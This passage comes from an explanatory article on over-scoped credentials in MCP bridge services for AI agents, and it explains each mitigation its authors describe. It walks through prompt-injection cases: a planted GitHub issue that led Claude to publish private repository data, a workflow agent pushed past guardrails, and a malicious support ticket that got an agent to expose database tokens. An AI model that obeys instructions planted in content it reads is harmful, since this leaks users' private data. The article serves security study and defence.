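# Over-scoped credentials in bridge services used by AI agents

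## How AI agents act through shared services and their credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other software, for example to query a database or send a message. Agents often use a bridge service, a shared service that takes their requests and carries them out in other systems with credentials that it holds or receives. A credential is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of permission, and its scope is the set of actions and data that it allows. An over-scoped credential allows more than its purpose requires.

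Over-scoped credentials were a problem long before AI agents. One broad credential is quicker to set up than several narrow ones, and it seldom causes trouble when the program using it does the same few things every day, but an agent's actions vary from day to day. If an agent can write to a private code repository and also reads a ticket tracker that accepts text from strangers, a weakness in the tracker can become a weakness in the repository without a person deciding on any of the steps in between.

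Many bridge services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Agents use MCP to find and call tools, each of which is one operation that a bridge service offers, such as reading a ticket or opening a pull request (a proposed change to a code base). A bridge service that uses MCP is called an MCP server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

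### One request, hop by hop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to read the newest bug report and propose a fix. The request makes four hops before it reaches the code.

The developer signs in to the application that runs the model, and the application checks the login. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), this application is called the host. According to MCP's *Architecture*, the host also enforces consent and security policy, and it opens one client to connect to each server it uses.

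Next the model reads the list of tools and their descriptions, then writes a structured call containing a tool's name and arguments. The call contains no credential. The host executes the call, and the host's developer decides how thoroughly it is checked first. Model Context Protocol's page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation. The same page recommends that a person be able to deny any call, but hosts may omit this option.

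The usual credential between client and MCP server is an OAuth token. OAuth is the common standard that lets a user authorize one application to act in another with a limited token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that the MCP server refuses the client's first request, which has no token, and directs the client to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The client opens a browser window there, the developer approves, and the client receives its token. The client must specify which MCP server it wants the token for. If the authorization server supports the feature, it issues an audience-bound token, which names the one service it is meant for and which other services must refuse. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server must check that the token is meant for it.

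Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a local process on the developer's machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's environment settings.

The last hop runs from the MCP server to the code host, the downstream system in this example. The server is not allowed to forward the token it received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls for a separate token from the downstream system's own authorization server. One reason, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that forwarded requests may appear in the downstream logs under an identity other than that of the server that sent them. Another is that if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token to access the others.

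Whoever sets up the bridge largely decides how much the separate credential allows. In *MCPs Identity Crisis*, the blogger peteski22 (2025) found no standard mechanism for this hop in the June 2025 version of the protocol and looked at what vendors did instead. The official MCP server for Grafana, a monitoring product, took from its settings a single token for a service account (an account that belongs to software, not a person). GitHub's server took one personal access token, and the server from Stripe, a payments company, took one secret key.

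The code host checks a credential, but that credential identifies the account behind the bridge. With a service account, the code host can determine from the token that the account may open a certain repository, but not whether this developer may open it, or whether the developer or the bug report prompted the agent to open it.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) trace the difficulty to two assumptions in OAuth's design: that a person is present to consent, and that permission passes only once, from one application to one service. But agents work long after the person has left, and they call several services within one task. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a broad, long-lived key. According to figures cited in the paper, 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 percent treat agents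 as identities in their own right.

An operator can improve the last hop with token exchange, which means trading a token for a new, usually narrower one that can record both the user and the agent acting for them. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) describes one form, in which an authorization server issues a new token recording the client, the MCP server and the resource, so that the downstream system can take all three into account. The need is greater when a vendor runs one bridge service for many customer organizations, called tenants, because the service must also keep each tenant's credentials away from every other tenant's requests.

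### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This classic statement comes from the opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that a narrow set of privileges limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In their example, an airline's reservation agents can book and cancel for passengers whose names they can supply, but only boarding agents can print a flight's full passenger list. A police request for the list therefore has to go to a manager at the right level.

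The principle of least privilege limits permissions to what a job requires, so someone must be able to define the job in advance. This is easy for a boarding agent. But an AI agent's job is whatever the user has just typed, and it changes from one request to the next. An operator who sets permissions once is therefore tempted to cover every job the agent might ever get.

Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to bridge services. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, and being skeptical of shortcuts that rely on the remembered result of an earlier check. Least common mechanism means minimizing the mechanisms that many users share and depend on, since each one is a possible path for information between users. A bridge service is such a mechanism. A service account that stands in for a whole team is what their glossary calls a "protection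 group", an entity with its own permissions that several individuals may use. In the system's records, that entity is accountable for a request, whichever individual was behind it.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler kept in a system directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about language feature use to a file in SYSX, so staff gave it a license to write in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

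Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse to write to all other directories, because sending output to another directory was a useful feature. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until staff added the license.

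The failure occurred, in Hardy's account, because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its license, and had no way to specify which one to use. A confused deputy is a program like this, which has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for that file to give.

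Like the compiler, a bridge service carries out one person's request with authority that may be much greater than that person's own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario. A company gives a patching agent broad write access to its file systems. A staff member outside the IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the staff member's permissions do too.

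The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation often uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an MCP server that presents one fixed identity to an outside service on behalf of many clients. Because the outside service remembers that the user consented to that identity, a malicious client can benefit from the consent unless the MCP server asks the user to approve each client separately. Hardy's broader meaning fits most of the cases below.

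### Width, concentration and choice

Three properties of a system can vary independently: how much access each credential grants, how many credentials are stored in one place, and who decides which calls to make. Discussions of agent security often conflate them, but fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

A single credential can be over-scoped even if it gives access to only one system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asks, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. An over-scoped token is worth more to a thief, and revoking it disrupts every workflow that depends on it, according to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance. The fix is to issue a token with narrower permissions.

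Privilege concentration occurs when one service holds permissions for many systems, so that whoever directs or compromises the service gains all of them. It can be severe even when each credential is as narrow as its system permits. Someone who compromises a service holding ten such credentials can still use all ten, and narrowing them further would stop the service from doing its work. To reduce concentration, an operator has to split the service or connect fewer systems to it at a time.

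A nightly backup script may hold broad credentials for a dozen systems, which makes it an attractive target for attackers, but it makes only the calls that a programmer wrote and a colleague could review beforehand. An agent with the same credentials chooses its calls as it runs, so nobody knows them in advance. Surapani and colleagues observe that with tool-using agents, the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different entities. In their view, this separation brings back the confused deputy problem.

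Real deployments tend to combine the three. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company puts an agent in charge of procurement, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action took place under a trusted identity. The company had not narrowed the agent's payment rights, kept contracts and payments in separate services, or checked each payment against the person who requested it. These are separate measures, and each would have helped.

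### What changes when a model chooses the calls

A reviewer can read an ordinary program and list the calls it might make, but an agent picks its tools at run time from a list that the server returns on request and that may change from day to day. Permission checks that run only at start-up are therefore poorly suited to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if the system does not recheck permission at each call. Checking every call applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to agents. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on the idea that a system should decide whether to authorize each action at the moment of the tool call.

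A model also reads text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Hardy's compiler accepted only a file name from its user, in one known place, whereas a model can follow instructions found anywhere in a web page, a ticket or an email, and it cannot reliably distinguish them from its user's request. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem with two diagrams of the same system. One traces who passed authority to whom, and the other traces where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox appears in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text from outsiders. Ordinary access control uses only the authority diagram, so it can confirm that the agent may send a message but cannot detect that the reason for sending it came from an attacker's email.

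Finally, agents chain calls without a person reviewing each one. Each call may be permitted even though the sequence does something no one would have approved. The agencies' guidance notes that agents may combine tools in unanticipated sequences, turning minor errors into major ones. Surapani and colleagues name run-time enforcement and limits on the combined effect of permitted calls as the two main gaps that remain.

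MCP's separation of servers offers only limited protection here. A ticket server cannot access a code server or read the full conversation, but the host combines what both servers return into one context for the model. Text from the ticket server can therefore influence a call to the code server, even though the two never exchange data directly. Neither server can detect this, because only the host has access to both exchanges.

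### Six authorization failures in MCP

Otsuka and colleagues list six ways in which authorization fails in MCP systems.

| Failure | How it arises |
|---|---|
| No per-tool authentication | An agent that authenticates to a server gains access to every tool on it, with no credential check for each tool. |
| Confused-deputy risk | Tools share the server's execution context, so input of low sensitivity can lead a tool to perform a sensitive action with the server's privileges. |
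| Privilege concentration | All tools sit behind one server, and a compromise of that server yields "the union of every tool's permissions". |
| Fragmented audit | Records of calls lie scattered across the logs of separate tools, and no single trail links a user's request to the calls that followed. |
| Overly broad tool discovery | The agent, and any text it takes in, gains sight of tools that it should never have seen. |
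| No binding between call and context | A call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it. |

The list synthesizes earlier writing on threats to agents, in particular a top-ten list from OWASP, a software security organization. It classifies failures but does not measure how common each one is. Otsuka and colleagues conclude from it that even a well-authenticated agent, working through a well-configured server, can accumulate far more permission than anyone meant to grant.

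"Well-configured" is too strong for some of the six. The Model Context Protocol's current page on tools allows a server to show each caller only the tools that caller's scopes permit, and the protocol's authorization rules allow a server to reject a call and ask for an additional scope. A server that uses both options addresses much of the missing per-tool check and the broad discovery. Many servers may not use them, but that is a fault in those servers.

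Privilege can remain concentrated even in a well-configured server. The protocol's checks apply to the token that a client presents to the server, so a server can perform all of them while holding administrator keys to five downstream systems. Good configuration also doesn't link a call to its justification, because a valid token shows that the caller may use a tool in general, but not why the caller is using it now.

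### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs one bridge service for five systems: a ticket tracker, a code host, a customer database, a chat service and a file store. Each system has one tool for reading and one for writing, so the bridge offers ten tools. For simplicity, each tool stands for one permission.

Write P₁ to P₁₀ for the permissions behind the ten tools. The bridge's authority A is their union, and the excess E is whatever remains of that union after subtracting N, the permissions that the task needs:

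A = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P₁₀

E = A \ N

The developer's bug fix needs three permissions: to read tickets, read code and write code. The other seven, including permission to write to the customer database, are excess.

Counting permissions understates the exposure, because a problem in one system can spread to another. A route exists from one system to another when the agent can read the first and write to the second in the same session. Each of the five systems has routes to the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 routes. The bug fix uses one of them, from tickets into code. In general, n systems have n × (n − 1) routes, so adding a sixth system would create ten more, and a set of ten systems would have 90.

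If the operator cuts the session down to the three permissions in N, the excess falls to zero and the routes fall from 20 to one. The job depends on the remaining route, and a stranger who can file a ticket can still try to influence what the agent writes into the code. Applying least privilege can't remove any more routes without breaking the job, so further protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a person who reads the proposed change before it takes effect.

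An agent limited to one system per session has no route between systems, provided that it keeps no memory or files from one session to the next. The developer must then copy the bug report across by hand, so a person again handles the transfer. The limit does not help within a single system, where a broadly scoped token can still connect public material with private, as it did in a demonstration against GitHub's MCP server.

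The figures hold only if each credential allows no more than its tool does. If the tool for reading tickets runs on an administrator's key, someone who directs the agent can only read tickets, but someone who breaks into the bridge and takes the key can do anything an administrator can. If the tool checks its input carelessly, someone directing the agent may be able to do the same. Splitting the bridge into five servers, each with one credential, would limit what an attacker gains by breaking into any one of them. However, anyone who can direct the agent could still use all 20 routes as long as a single session connects to all five servers.

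## GitHub's MCP server: one token for public and private code

GitHub stores each software project's files and their history in a repository. Anyone can read a public repository and file an issue (a bug report or request) there, but only people the owner has given access can see a private one. Many developers keep both kinds under one account. GitHub's official MCP server acts for that account with a single token, so an agent can read a stranger's issue and the developer's private code in the same conversation unless the developer has limited the token's access.

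### The demonstration of May 2025

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, showed how using one token for public and private code can leak private data. Their *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository, containing a Pacman game, and several private ones, containing personal projects. The researchers connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Playing an attacker with no special access, they filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

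Playing the user, they asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude found the planted one and followed its instructions. It read from the private repositories, then put what it found in a pull request in the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

A pull request only proposes changes, and *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from the news site heise online, notes that the private information did not go directly into the project's files. But everyone can see a pull request in a public repository as soon as it opens, so code review, the usual human check on an agent's changes, would have come after the leak.

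The server's code was not at fault, since the server held a valid token that permitted every call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that everything had worked as designed, and Invariant Labs said that GitHub could not solve the problem alone through server patches. In earlier attacks on MCP, the attacker had tampered with a tool, but here all the tools were trustworthy. The token was too broad, because the request concerned only the public repository, and nothing checked whether private text was being sent to a public place.

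The researchers gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the leak can happen. Invariant Labs also sells tools for detecting such attacks. Still, nobody seriously disputed the facts, and the US National Security Agency later cited the case.

### Why approving each call was not enough

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user who read every request could have stopped the agent from opening a private repository. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

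flyingpenguin's blog post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* ridicules the finding and objects that the attack works only on people who turn off their security prompts or click through them unread. That is true, but people tend to do these things. DevClass described "confirmation fatigue": a prompt protects users only if they check all the details of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent works intensively.

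Most of the calls in the demonstration looked ordinary, because coding agents routinely list issues, read files and open pull requests. The warning signs were the name of a repository the user had not mentioned and, later, a few lines of text inside a proposed change. Someone approving dozens of calls an hour could easily miss both.

Products have since moved further from asking users to approve each call. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. In this mode, the software approves most actions itself.

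### Willison's three conditions

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a general account of when such leaks are possible. An agent is exposed when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

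If any of these conditions is missing, an attacker cannot steal data this way. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because data can leave through a web request, an image that the agent loads, or a link that it offers the user to click.

GitHub's server met all three conditions by itself. Issues contained the untrusted content, private repositories held the data, and pull requests provided a way to send the data out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his first comment on the case, Willison wrote that he had mainly worried about people combining several MCP servers, one for each condition. Because GitHub's server combined all three, MCP's separation of servers offered no protection. A later demonstration against the database service Supabase met the same conditions.

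On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter proposed that an agent should never have private data, hostile text and a way to send data out in the same session, only two of the three at most. Another replied that an agent with private data and hostile text can still change or delete the data, even if it can't send it anywhere. The rule guards against theft, so an operator who worries about damage needs other limits as well.

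Willison was also skeptical of "guardrail" products that promise to detect these attacks. A vendor may advertise that its product catches 95 percent of them, but he considers that a failing grade in web security, and malicious instructions can be phrased in endless ways.

### A narrower token or a narrower session

Many readers thought the user had simply issued the wrong token. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that cover only chosen repositories, and a Hacker News commenter pointed out that the attack would have failed with a token for only the repository in use. flyingpenguin made the same argument and called the case a misconfiguration. They were right about the demonstration, because the user asked only about the public repository, and a token limited to it would have kept the agent from reading any private ones.

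In the Hacker News thread, Beurer-Kellner agreed that broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Others described how hard the narrow tokens were to set up. One imagined a user facing 20 to 30 separate permissions, giving up, and creating an older "classic" token with access to everything and no expiry date. Another could not find a setting that covered his own repositories but excluded those of the organizations he belonged to. These are anecdotes, but they help explain why a fix that had existed for years was often not used.

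Invariant Labs said that token permissions often impose rigid limits on what an agent can do. It proposed leaving the token unchanged and placing software between the agent and the server to monitor the calls. Its example policy raises a violation if two calls in a session name different repositories or different owners. An agent can then work on any of the user's repositories, but only one per session. In the demonstration, this policy would have stopped Claude when it first tried to read a private repository.

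A token limit is harder to get around than a session rule because GitHub enforces it regardless of what the agent or host does. The session rule works only if every call passes through monitoring software that can identify which repositories the call touches. This is difficult for searches because one search can return results from several repositories, as the developer gokhanarkan noted in a change to GitHub's server. The software must also identify which calls belong together. GitHub (2026) announced that the MCP version of July 28, 2026 removes sessions from the protocol, so a session rule now needs another way to group calls, such as by conversation in the host.

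### A task that needs two repositories

Both proposals suit a job within one repository. Suppose instead that a stranger reports a bug in a developer's public library, and the developer also has a private application that uses the library. The correction may belong in the application (the "private fix"), or it may belong in the library but require the agent to read the application's code to understand the bug (the "public fix").

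| Limit | Private fix | Public fix |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one repository | Impossible with one token | Impossible with one token |
| One repository per session | Impossible in one session | Impossible in one session |
| One token that can read and write both repositories | Possible, but private code can leak | Possible, but private code can leak |
| Read-only token for the public repository and a separate read-write token for the private one | Possible, and the agent cannot post in the public repository | Impossible, because the agent cannot change the library |

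The complaint that token limits are too rigid therefore applies equally to the one-repository rule. A developer can relax the rule for a particular task, probably more easily than they can create a new token. But once the rule allows access to both repositories, it no longer prevents a leak from one to the other.

A token limited to two repositories is still much better than one for the whole account. If the developer has ten private repositories, an account-wide token exposes all ten to the planted issue, while the narrower token exposes one.

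The pair of tokens in the last row protects the private fix by leaving the agent no way to publish on GitHub, provided that it has no other tool that can send data out. Dividing permissions cannot make the public fix safe, because that task requires all three of Willison's conditions: a stranger's text, private code and a public place to write. The developer can either keep the stranger's text away from the agent or check what the agent is about to publish. GitHub has since built controls of both kinds.

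### What GitHub added

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If the scan finds a secret, such as a key or token, the server blocks the call, though most users can override the block. By mid-2026, according to GitHub, the protection also covered private repositories whose owners use its Advanced Security product. Scanning can prevent especially harmful leaks, since a stolen key may open other systems, but GitHub warned from the start that it would not stop leaks of other data. The text in the Invariant demonstration would probably have passed the scan, because a salary and a plan to move abroad are not secrets in this sense.

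A month later, GitHub (2025) released its hosted server for general use, with OAuth sign-in and short-lived credentials as an alternative to personal access tokens. A thief has less time to use a short-lived token, but the attacker in the demonstration never had the token and needed only an agent that had it.

Since the December 2025 release, the server has filtered issues and pull requests before the agent reads them, removing invisible characters, hidden HTML and other text that a human reader would not see. The filter is on by default, but it does not remove ordinary visible text, which the planted issue in the demonstration used.

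The same release introduced lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from authors with push access, meaning the right to change the code directly. If someone else wrote an issue or pull request, the server returns an error, and it filters outsiders' comments and reviews out of discussions. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the attacker had no push access, so Invariant Labs' statement about server patches was too strong. However, lockdown mode also hides legitimate contributions from outsiders.

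Lockdown mode also keeps the agent from seeing honest reports by strangers. Someone had proposed a similar filter soon after the demonstration, and DevClass called it "interesting but crude" for this reason. The user in the demonstration wanted help with public issues, and lockdown mode would have hidden every issue from an outsider. GitHub lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the tasks for which users may turn the mode off.

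Lockdown mode can also hide more than intended. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a test on a public repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server withheld an outsider's issue, as expected, but also withheld one whose author apparently had push access. The error message indicated that the tester's token was not allowed to look up the author's rights. The mode also does not filter private repositories or stop a trusted contributor from pasting a stranger's text into a comment.

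In January 2026 GitHub made the server hide tools that the user's token does not permit. This applies only to classic tokens, whose permissions the server can look up when it starts. With a fine-grained token, the agent still sees every tool, and GitHub refuses any call the token does not allow. With OAuth, the server requests further permissions as the agent needs them. Hiding tools prevents calls that GitHub would have refused anyway, but it does not reduce the token's permissions. In the demonstration, the token permitted every call Claude made, so none of the tools involved would have been hidden.

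Users can also limit the tools directly, either by enabling them individually, an option added in the December release, or by using GitHub's read-only mode, which lets the agent read code and issues but not push changes. Read-only mode blocks the method the demonstration used to get data out. It also prevents the agent from making either fix in the example above until the developer turns it off.

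### The same leak without a user

*GitLost*, a July 2026 report by Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security, describes a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product in which repository events start an AI agent. The affected workflow ran when an issue was assigned. It read the issue, could reply with a comment, and could read other repositories in the organization, including private ones. Levi's team filed an innocent-looking issue in a public repository, and the agent posted a file from a private repository as a public comment.

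GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers found a wording that got past them. The credential was again too broad, because answering an issue in one repository does not normally require reading all the others. Approval of each call could not have helped, because the workflow ran automatically with nobody there to ask. Lockdown mode would have kept an outsider's issue from the agent, but a workflow that answers issues from the public has to read them.

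### A shared credential inside the safeguard

Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own credential problem. The server's January 2026 release included an HTTP mode, in which one running copy serves a whole team and each request carries the user's own token, so the team does not share a single token. But the lockdown checks did not follow the rule of using each user's own token.

Lockdown mode checks with GitHub whether the repository is private and whether the author has push access before it shows the agent a piece of content. The server kept the answers in a cache that it created when the first user connected, and the cache also kept that user's connection to GitHub. The server reused this cache for later users and discarded their own connections for lockdown checks, so every check ran with the first user's credentials until the server stopped.

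NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the affected versions as 0.22.0 until 1.1.2, which contains the fix. The fault arose only in HTTP mode with lockdown turned on. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces GitHub's advisory, which rates the severity as medium, at 6 out of 10, and describes three consequences:

- One check compared user names and always used the first user's name, so it gave wrong results for everyone else.
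- The server judged repositories by what the first user could see. If a later user had different access, it could wrongly treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model.
- If the first user's token expired or someone revoked it, every check failed until a restart.

The last consequence is especially awkward because people normally revoke a token when they suspect it was stolen, and doing so here would have broken lockdown mode for the whole team.

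None of the three involves one user reading another's private repositories. The fault is closer to the one in Hardy's compiler, because the server had authority from several people and used the wrong person's. The shared cache is also an example of the common mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize.

The security company Aikido describes an earlier error in the safeguard, fixed in version 1.0.3, that could make lockdown mode misjudge an author's push access or a repository's privacy and let hostile content through. The filter depends on looking up permissions correctly for each user, and GitHub had to fix that lookup twice.

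### Labels that follow the data

The server is still a general tool for the whole account. GitHub (2026) describes version 1.4.0, released on June 17, as a tool for working "across any repository you have access to". GitHub has since released newer versions. The developer still decides how much the token covers.

GitHub has also begun to prepare for a finer-grained control, which could help with tasks that need two repositories. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes the general method. Each piece of data gets security labels when the agent reads it, and the labels carry over from one tool call to the next. Before a call runs, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool.

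GitHub's server now includes the labels. The code's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), defines two pairs of labels, public or private and trusted or untrusted. Later versions cover files, commits and other results, according to pkg.go.dev. When a search returns results from several repositories, the server combines their labels by taking the stricter one, according to gokhanarkan, whose change applied only in the server's experimental mode. The labels don't block anything by themselves, because a separate service enforces them.

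With such an engine, a developer could let an agent work on the public fix with access to both repositories. If the agent had read private code, the engine could stop it before it wrote to the public library and ask the developer to inspect the text. The private fix would not trigger this check, since private data may go to a private place. But the stranger's report would be labeled "untrusted", and a cautious policy could require a review before the agent changed any code in response to it. In both cases the developer would answer one question at the risky step instead of dozens along the way.

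A draft GitHub specification takes a simpler approach, in which a gateway would check the agent's access against a list of permitted repositories while the agent runs. The limit would hold even if the developer had given the server a token for the whole account.

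## Database bridge services: administrator keys and unchecked input

A database can apply access rules to individual records, which gives much finer control than a list of permitted repositories. Those rules have no effect if an agent connects with a credential that is exempt from them. In July 2025, a demonstration against Supabase, a company that hosts databases for app developers, used an agent with such a credential. At about the same time, security researchers found that several of Anthropic's example MCP servers did not properly check the text that agents sent them. These weaknesses can combine if a server with poor input checks lets a stranger's text into a database and an agent with wide permissions later reads that text and acts on it.

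### Row-level security and the key that skips it

Supabase runs Postgres, an open-source database that stores data in tables of rows. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, Postgres makes two checks before allowing access to a table. Grants determine whether a role, meaning a database identity with its own permissions, may read, add, change or delete rows in that table. Policies, which provide row-level security, determine which rows the role may work on.

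A policy works like a condition that the database adds to every query. Suppose an app keeps all its users' to-do items in one table, with a column for the owner. If a policy requires the owner to match the signed-in user, a request for every item returns only that user's items. Because the database enforces the condition, it applies even if the app's programmer forgot to filter the results or someone reaches the table through another program.

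Supabase assigns each request from an app to one of two roles, one for signed-in users and one for everyone else. It also has a service role for a developer's own back-end programs, such as a billing job that has to read every customer's records. The service role bypasses row-level security, so Supabase's *Securing your data* tells developers never to expose its key in the part of an app that runs on users' devices. In PostgreSQL itself, according to its documentation, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row security, and table owners normally do too.

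### What a support message could cause

*When AI Has Root*, a blog post from Pomerium, which sells access gateways for agents, describes the demonstration that researchers at General Analysis built around a support desk. A customer could only open a ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had connected it to Supabase's MCP server with the service role.

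The developer asked the agent to list the latest support tickets. One of them, which an attacker had submitted through the ordinary customer form, contained instructions for the agent. According to the researchers quoted by Willison (2025) in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the agent could read a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker would then only have to reload the ticket to read the tokens.

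The support desk's design would have prevented this, because the people who normally read tickets could not open the token table. The developer's agent could, although it did not need that access to list tickets. Nothing checked the agent's queries against the developer's request, and the database accepted them all because the service role permits everything.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but added that an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as this one did. Both statements are correct, since Postgres applied its rules and those rules exempt the service role, but the tokens would still have been exposed. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. General Analysis had only shown that such a leak was possible.

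### Supabase's reply

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News that the company had added protections a few weeks earlier. It had begun recommending read-only access in its documentation and wrapping every query result in text that discourages the model from following instructions in the data. It had also written tests to confirm that the attack failed even against less capable models. The engineer said the published attacks stopped working after these changes, but called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or replied to its messages.

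Other commenters were unimpressed by the word "discourage". One wondered how to explain to a security team that the best available protection was to ask a model not to reveal secrets. By September, Supabase largely agreed. It wrote, under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", that the wrapping and its experiments with using models to detect dangerous content had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

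Supabase's main advice is now never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers, and to use a separate development database with invented or disguised records instead. This works well when developers do it, because a stolen table of invented records is worth little. But the people who most need this advice will find it hardest to follow. Supabase acknowledged that many of its users build apps largely by prompting an AI, work alone and have only one database, the live one.

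### Read-only mode, project scoping and narrower tokens

For developers who do connect real data, Supabase recommends read-only mode, in which the MCP server runs every query as a Postgres user that cannot write and switches off the other tools that make changes. With these limits, the agent in the demonstration could not have posted the tokens in the ticket. It could still have read them, and a second tool in the same session, such as one that sends email, could have leaked them. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, and Willison urged the company to warn users about it more explicitly.

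Project scoping limits the server to one Supabase project, which typically holds one app and its database. Without it, the agent can reach every project in the organization, according to Supabase's page for the server's code. This helps a developer with several projects, but it would not have stopped the demonstrated leak, because the tickets and tokens were in the same database.

Developers choose both settings through the server address they give their agent. The address Supabase's dashboard generates includes them, but a developer who enters the plain address gets neither. The settings restrict only the bridge service, and the credential behind it could allow much broader access. In its instructions for the server, Supabase told developers who set up their own OAuth connection to grant write access to every available scope, because the MCP server did not yet support finer ones.

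Personal access tokens had the same problem. Until August 2026, a token could do anything its owner's account could do, across every organization and project. Supabase (2026) acknowledged this when it began to introduce scoped tokens. At first these did not work with the MCP server, so Supabase told anyone who needed the server to create an account-wide token. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, tokens from the dashboard are now scoped by default, and an agent can call only the MCP tools that its token's permissions allow.

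Account-wide tokens remain available, and they also cover projects the owner creates or joins later. Even a scoped token might not have prevented the leak, because its permissions apply to a project's whole database, not individual tables. A token that lets an agent read tickets also lets it read whatever else the agent's database role can see.

Supabase (2026) also changed whose permissions the agent uses. Before August 2026, only an organization's owners could authorize the connection between Supabase and Claude. In the new version for companies, an administrator approves the connection once, and each employee's queries run with that employee's own role. An employee with read-only access therefore gets an agent with read-only access, but a developer whose role allows access to the token table still gets an agent that can read it. The feature also requires paid business plans, which a person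 building an app alone is unlikely to have.

Supabase also publishes a separate MCP server that lets an app's users reach the app's data. This server relies on the app's existing permissions and row-level security policies, so it is the closest to a direct fix for the exemption. An agent that connected as an ordinary customer would see only that customer's records. But the agent could not do the work that developers use the main server for, such as changing the structure of tables.

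### The SQLite server: a query built from unchecked text

Supabase's server worked as designed, but Anthropic's example server for SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file, had a bug. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes the bug, a flaw called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and an injection occurs when the database treats part of someone's text as a command.

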